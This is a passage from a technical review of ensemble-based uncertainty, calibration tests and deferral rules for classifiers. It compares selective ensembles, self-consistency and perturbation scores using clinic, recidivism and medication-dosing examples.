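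The test doesn't penalise excessive spread either. An ensemble with one member that always gives 0 and another that always gives 1 covers every possible probability, so some weighted average of the two must be calibrated. *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (2022), which introduced an earlier version of the test with the same weights for all cases, says the range should be as small as possible while still containing the truth. The test therefore can't show a developer whether a dropout rate makes the spread too wide.

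In simulations, the 2025 test wrongly rejected calibrated ensembles about as often as intended, while the earlier version usually rejected them too rarely. The researchers also applied the new test to deep ensembles and to dropout networks with rates of 0.2 and 0.5, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The dropout networks were less well calibrated. But the results differed considerably between four measures of calibration error, so the test is itself sensitive to which measure is used.

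*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes the epistemic calibration error, a single number for two-class problems. Across all cases that receive the same set of probabilities from the ensemble's members, the average squared distance between those probabilities and the observed frequency should equal the variance the ensemble reports. The error is the average gap between these two quantities.

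This sounds like a check on the size of the spread, but Hoarau's own proof implies that it isn't. The average squared distance always equals

(observed frequency − mean probability)² + reported variance,

so the reported variance cancels and only the squared error of the mean remains. Suppose one ensemble gives every patient 0.79 and 0.81, and another gives every patient 0.60 and 1.00. If 80% of the patients have the disease, both ensembles score a perfect zero. A clinic that defers when the standard deviation exceeds 0.1 would keep every patient with the first ensemble and defer every patient with the second.

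The measure can detect hidden groups that ordinary calibration misses. In the earlier example of two cameras, a score of 0.80 corresponded to 95% accuracy for one camera and 65% for the other. Suppose the score is an ensemble's mean probability of disease, and the members' predictions are close together for the new camera's photographs but vary widely for the old one's. The epistemic calibration error is then 0.15² = 0.0225, because each camera's accuracy differs from the score by 0.15.

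A clinic that defers patients based on the spread should want such a difference. Hoarau proves that when the epistemic calibration error is zero, the spread carries no information about the outcome beyond the mean probability. Deferring on the spread then can't produce fewer errors than deferring the same number of patients on the mean alone. An error of zero therefore undermines the usual reason for using the spread to decide who sees a specialist, at least on data like those in the test.

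The published scores are also hard to interpret, because cases with identical sets of probabilities are rare and Hoarau has to group similar ones. Suppose one ensemble member gives the two patients in a group probabilities of 0.6 and 1.0, and the other gives them 1.0 and 0.6. Both members average 0.8 over the group, so the squared distance no longer includes their disagreement, but the reported variance of 0.04 still does. If patients like these have the disease 80% of the time, the formula gives an error of 0.04 instead of zero.

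Grouping may explain why a random forest of 100 trees scored 0.03 to 0.04 on ten tasks made from CIFAR-10, while dropout networks and deep ensembles scored 0.01 or less. If grouping had no effect on the score, 0.04 would imply gaps of about 0.2 between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, but the forest's ordinary calibration error never exceeded 0.04. Gaps in opposite directions could cancel out in the ordinary measure, but grouping is a simpler explanation.

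A clinic with enough graded photographs can check whether its spread is useful. It can take patients with nearly the same mean probability, divide them into those with a large spread and those with a small one, and compare the error rates. In the two-camera example, the error rate is 35% in the large-spread group and 5% in the small-spread group. With 200 photographs in each group, chance alone would produce a difference of only about 4 points.

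## Ways to make deferral less sensitive

If retraining changes many deferral decisions, a developer can average several models, defer the cases where the models disagree, or change the rule that turns scores into decisions.

### Averaging over seeds

Averaging the estimates of several models shrinks the random part of the error. In the clinic example, each model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.02, and two retrained models made different deferral decisions on 4.5% of photographs. The average of ten independent models has a standard deviation of 0.02/√10, or about 0.006, so decisions based on two such averages would differ on 1.4% of photographs. Halving that rate takes 40 models in each average, and the clinic has to run all of them on every photograph.

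Averaging can also hide the disagreement that should have led to deferral. Suppose eight members give a photograph a 0.95 probability of disease and two give it 0.30. The average is 0.82, so a clinic that acts above 0.80 would act, just as it would if all ten had given 0.82, even though two of the ten models would have deferred the patient on their own. Averaging can instead cause deferral when confident members are more evenly split. In the earlier table of five photographs, the models gave the last one 0.85, 0.90 and 0.15, and none of them deferred it, but their average of 0.63 does lead to deferral. A majority vote hides more disagreement than an average, because 51 votes to 50 gives the same answer as 101 to 0. Once the models exist, keeping the spread alongside the average takes no extra work.

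### Averaging over checkpoints and hyperparameters

A single training run can supply the members of an ensemble with less computation than training several networks. Rabanser combines predictions from checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training, and abstains when those predictions are unstable. The method needs no change to the architecture or the loss, and he reports that it matches or beats the best existing methods at selective prediction. But he also illustrates how late checkpoints from one run sit close together around one solution, while separate runs end in different ones. Stable checkpoints are therefore weak evidence that another seed would have given the same decision.

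Averaging over seeds also doesn't remove the effect of any hyperparameter that the averaged models share. In the audit example, the dropout rate contributed 0.00092 to the variance of one patient's score and the seed contributed 0.0004. Averaging ten seeds at one rate leaves a variance of 0.00096, which is 73% of the original. Averaging ten models that each have their own randomly chosen rate and seed leaves 10%.

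Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, build ensembles of networks that differ in both hyperparameters and random seed. They train networks with many random hyperparameter settings, then repeatedly add whichever one most improves the ensemble's score on validation data. They retrain each chosen setting with several seeds and select again from the larger pool. With 50 settings and an ensemble of four, this takes at most 66 training runs, compared with 54 for searching 50 settings and then training the best one with four seeds. The two ensembles need about the same compute to run.

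They report better results than ordinary deep ensembles on image classification with four architectures. This is evidence that the method improves predictions, but it doesn't show how many deferral decisions would change if a developer repeated the whole procedure. Members are selected to get the best validation score, not sampled evenly from reasonable settings, so using a different validation set could lead to different members.

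### Abstaining unless the vote is clear

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, use a statistical test to decide whether the models in an ensemble agree enough to give an answer. Each model votes for an answer, and the test computes the probability that fair coin flips would split the votes for the top two answers at least as unevenly. If this probability is at most α, which they set to 0.05, the ensemble gives the answer with the most votes. Otherwise it abstains. They prove that the ensemble has at most an α chance of giving an answer other than the one most common among all possible retrained models.

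The table shows the votes needed when only two answers receive any, and the abstention rates for networks that differed only in their seed.

| Models | Votes needed | Abstention, German credit data | Abstention, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | impossible | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 9 | 29.1% | 2.6–5.9% |
| 15 | 12 | 20.5% | 1.8–4.2% |
| 20 | 15 | 16.5% | 1.4–3.6% |

An ensemble of five models always abstains because even a unanimous vote would have a probability of 0.0625 if each model voted by flipping a fair coin. The German credit networks had only 800 training cases, which probably explains their high abstention rate.

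At least one pair of single networks gave conflicting answers on 57% of the German test cases and on 4% to 10% of those in the other datasets. Ordinary ensembles conflicted less often, and no pair of selective ensembles conflicted on any test case.

That zero almost certainly excludes cases where one ensemble answers and another abstains, which are the flips that matter for deferral. Suppose 90% of all possible models would give a patient the same answer, and an ensemble answers only when at least nine of its ten models agree. Ten random models would meet that threshold 74% of the time, so two such ensembles would make different deferral decisions about her 39% of the time. She would almost never get contradictory diagnoses, but whether she sees a specialist would still depend on which ten models the developer happened to train.

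### Self-consistency

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, set a fixed level of agreement instead. They train 101 models, each on its own random resample of the training data, and compute the share of pairs that agree on a case. If *B*₀ models give one answer and *B*₁ the other, with *B* models in all, then

self-consistency = 1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ / (*B*(*B* − 1)).

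The ensemble abstains below 0.75, so at least 87 of the 101 models must agree for it to make a prediction. In a second version, each of the 101 voters is a majority vote of many models. The table gives results on the COMPAS recidivism data, with ranges that cover white and non-white defendants.

| Type of model | Error of single models | Abstention, single voters | Error on the rest | Abstention, grouped voters | Error on the rest |
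|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 33% | 22–23% | 28–29% | 4% | 31–32% |
| Decision tree | 38–39% | 62–64% | 22–24% | 12–15% | 32–33% |
| Random forest | 36–37% | 54% | 23–24% | 11% | 30–32% |

Making each voter in the ensemble a majority vote of many models cuts abstention sharply without adding any information about the defendants. Suppose 60% of all models would predict that someone will reoffend. Self-consistency among single models is 0.52, so the ensemble abstains. If each voter is the majority of 51 independent models, about 93% of the voters predict reoffending, self-consistency rises to 0.87, and the ensemble makes a prediction.

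Single voters show whether the data settle the case for one model, while grouped voters show whether another ensemble would give the same answer. A court that wants only repeatable output could use grouped voters, but it would be repeating a prediction that 40% of models contradict. With random forests, using single voters gives the lower total loss as long as a deferral counts as less than about 0.4 of an error.

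The same distinction separates self-consistency from selective ensembles. Selective ensembles use a statistical test that becomes easier to pass as votes accumulate, so with 1,000 models a 54% majority is enough. A self-consistency threshold of 0.75 always requires about 85%. Cooper and colleagues argue that selective ensembles therefore do not address the arbitrariness they describe. A clinic that wants to defer patients whose diagnosis depends on the training run should require a fixed level of agreement, and add models only to measure agreement more precisely.

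### Estimating disagreement from fewer models

Training 101 models is out of reach for many teams. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, propose a score that works with any number of models, including one:

score = |average probability − 0.5| − average change under small perturbations.

The score is the margin, or the average probability's distance from an even split, minus a measure of how much the predictions change under noise. To calculate the second term, the method adds small random noise to the model's internal representation of the input and measures how far each model's probability moves. If the average probability is 0.85 and the noise moves the models' probabilities by 0.10 on average, the score is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25. The system defers when the score is below a threshold.

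They compared the score with actual retraining by fine-tuning 100 language models with different seeds for each task. The tasks included recognising paraphrases and predicting income. The score from one model had a rank correlation of 0.66 to 0.79 with how often pairs of the 100 disagreed. With ten models, the correlation rose to between 0.73 and 0.89. The margin alone, which measures a model's ordinary confidence, reached 0.63 to 0.79, so the perturbations added little to the single-model result.

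A single model's decisions matched those of the 100-model ensemble in 73% to 85% of cases, counting both whether the answer was right and whether the system deferred. Ten models matched in 88% to 95% of cases, though this is slightly inflated because all ten came from the same 100. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that one model is not enough.

On one paraphrase task, their single models made a different deferral decision from the full ensemble on 21% of sentence pairs, and their ensembles of ten did so on 9%. Single models also let errors through on 6.8% of all pairs, compared with 1.7% for the full ensemble. But the full ensemble deferred 38% of pairs and single models only 21%, so some of the reduction in errors comes from deferring more pairs, regardless of which ones.

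With 30 models, 7% of decisions still differed from the full ensemble's, and nearly all of these were pairs that only the full ensemble deferred. A likely cause is that the researchers set the threshold 0.01 lower for the smaller ensembles. If so, that 0.01 difference changed almost as many decisions as replacing the full ensemble with ten models.

The accompanying theorem offers little help with difficult cases. It shows that small ensembles will recognise a stable case as stable, but it assumes that every model's prediction for that case is close to the average.

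### Operating rules

Some measures don't change the models, such as deferring a fixed share of cases. When patients arrive one at a time, the clinic has no batch to rank, so it might compare each photograph with the last 1,000, which makes each decision depend partly on earlier patients. A looser version caps the share of cases deferred. Banerjee and colleagues choose the strictest threshold that keeps the deferral rate below the ensemble's error rate plus 15 percentage points.

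Recalibrating after every model change avoids applying an old threshold to scores on a new scale. But Cavus found that recalibration can add disagreement, so with few labelled cases it is often safer to adjust only the threshold.

A review band replaces the single threshold with two. Suppose the clinic acts above 0.82, defers to a specialist below 0.78, and gives photographs in between to a nurse for a quick check. With the same density of cases and the same random errors as before, the effect on 10,000 photographs is:

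| Rule | Cases in the band | Switch between acting and specialist | Move into or out of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 0.80 | none | 451 | none |
| Band from 0.78 to 0.82 | 800 | 40 | about 820 |

The band nearly eliminates the most serious flips, but more patients than before get a different route through the clinic. The 800 checks are worthwhile only if the nurse looks at the photograph, because if she just rounds the score, the model's random error still determines the decision.

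The clinic can get the same reduction to 40 without extra checks by keeping each old decision unless the new score passes the threshold by at least 0.04. This rule works only for patients whom the clinic scores again, such as those waiting for an appointment when an update arrives. A new patient may therefore get a different decision from an existing patient with the same score. If the update corrects a fault, the rule also preserves some of the old model's mistakes. The clinic could limit the harm by applying the rule only to old deferrals and letting the new model overturn old decisions to act.

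### Agreement on a wrong answer

The most serious objection to deferring on disagreement is that all the models in an ensemble can agree on a wrong answer. When the ten-model selective ensembles recommended doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, abstaining made their answers far more consistent but hardly more accurate. They answered 95% of cases and were right on 69.5% of those, compared with 68.8% of all cases without abstaining.

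In some tasks, errors are more common where models disagree. On a census dataset used to predict income, Cooper and colleagues found an error rate near 40% among the cases on which their random forests abstained, compared with 8% among the rest. Varying more than the random seed can help, as separate pretraining did for reward models, but no ensemble can recover a fact that is missing from every record. The clinic therefore still needs to check some of the cases on which the models are confident and unanimous against real outcomes.

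### Too many cases for the reviewers

An ensemble that abstains on 54% of cases may overload the specialists who take them, causing more mistakes. Suppose specialists get 5% of diagnoses wrong when they see 1,000 photographs and 10% wrong when they hurry through 2,000. Their errors rise from 50 to 200. Deferring the second thousand therefore reduces total errors only if the ensemble would have got more than 15% of them wrong, even though the specialists' error rate across all 2,000 is 10%.

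The extra work and any delay can also affect some groups more than others. In the census data, the random forests abstained on 28% of men and 11% of women. Cooper and colleagues say this imbalance is arguably better than giving one group more arbitrary predictions, and that such gaps were rare in their tests. Their argument holds if the human decision is better than the model's and arrives in time.

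Grouping voters and capping deferrals both reduce the number of deferred cases, but they do so by acting without review on cases where single models disagree. If limited capacity forces a clinic to do this, it should use expected harm to choose which cases to still defer. Vote counts are too coarse for this, since ten models can split a yes-or-no vote in only six ways, ignoring which answer has the majority.

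### The ensemble's own settings

An ensemble adds more settings, including the number of members, the required agreement and the size of the perturbations. Going from ten models to five turned a usable selective ensemble into one that never answers. Using an ensemble may therefore only shift the sensitivity from the settings of the individual models to those of the ensemble.

Using an ensemble does, to some extent, move the problem to a new set of settings, but these can be easier to justify. A developer can more easily explain to a patient why 85% of models must agree than why a particular random seed was used. Adding models also predictably shrinks the error from having too few, and building the ensemble twice shows how many decisions still change.

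This reply works well for seeds, because the training program defines how to draw a new one, but nothing comparable exists for architectures or dropout rates. Two teams with different lists of reasonable settings will build different ensembles, and adding more members from each list won't make the ensembles agree.
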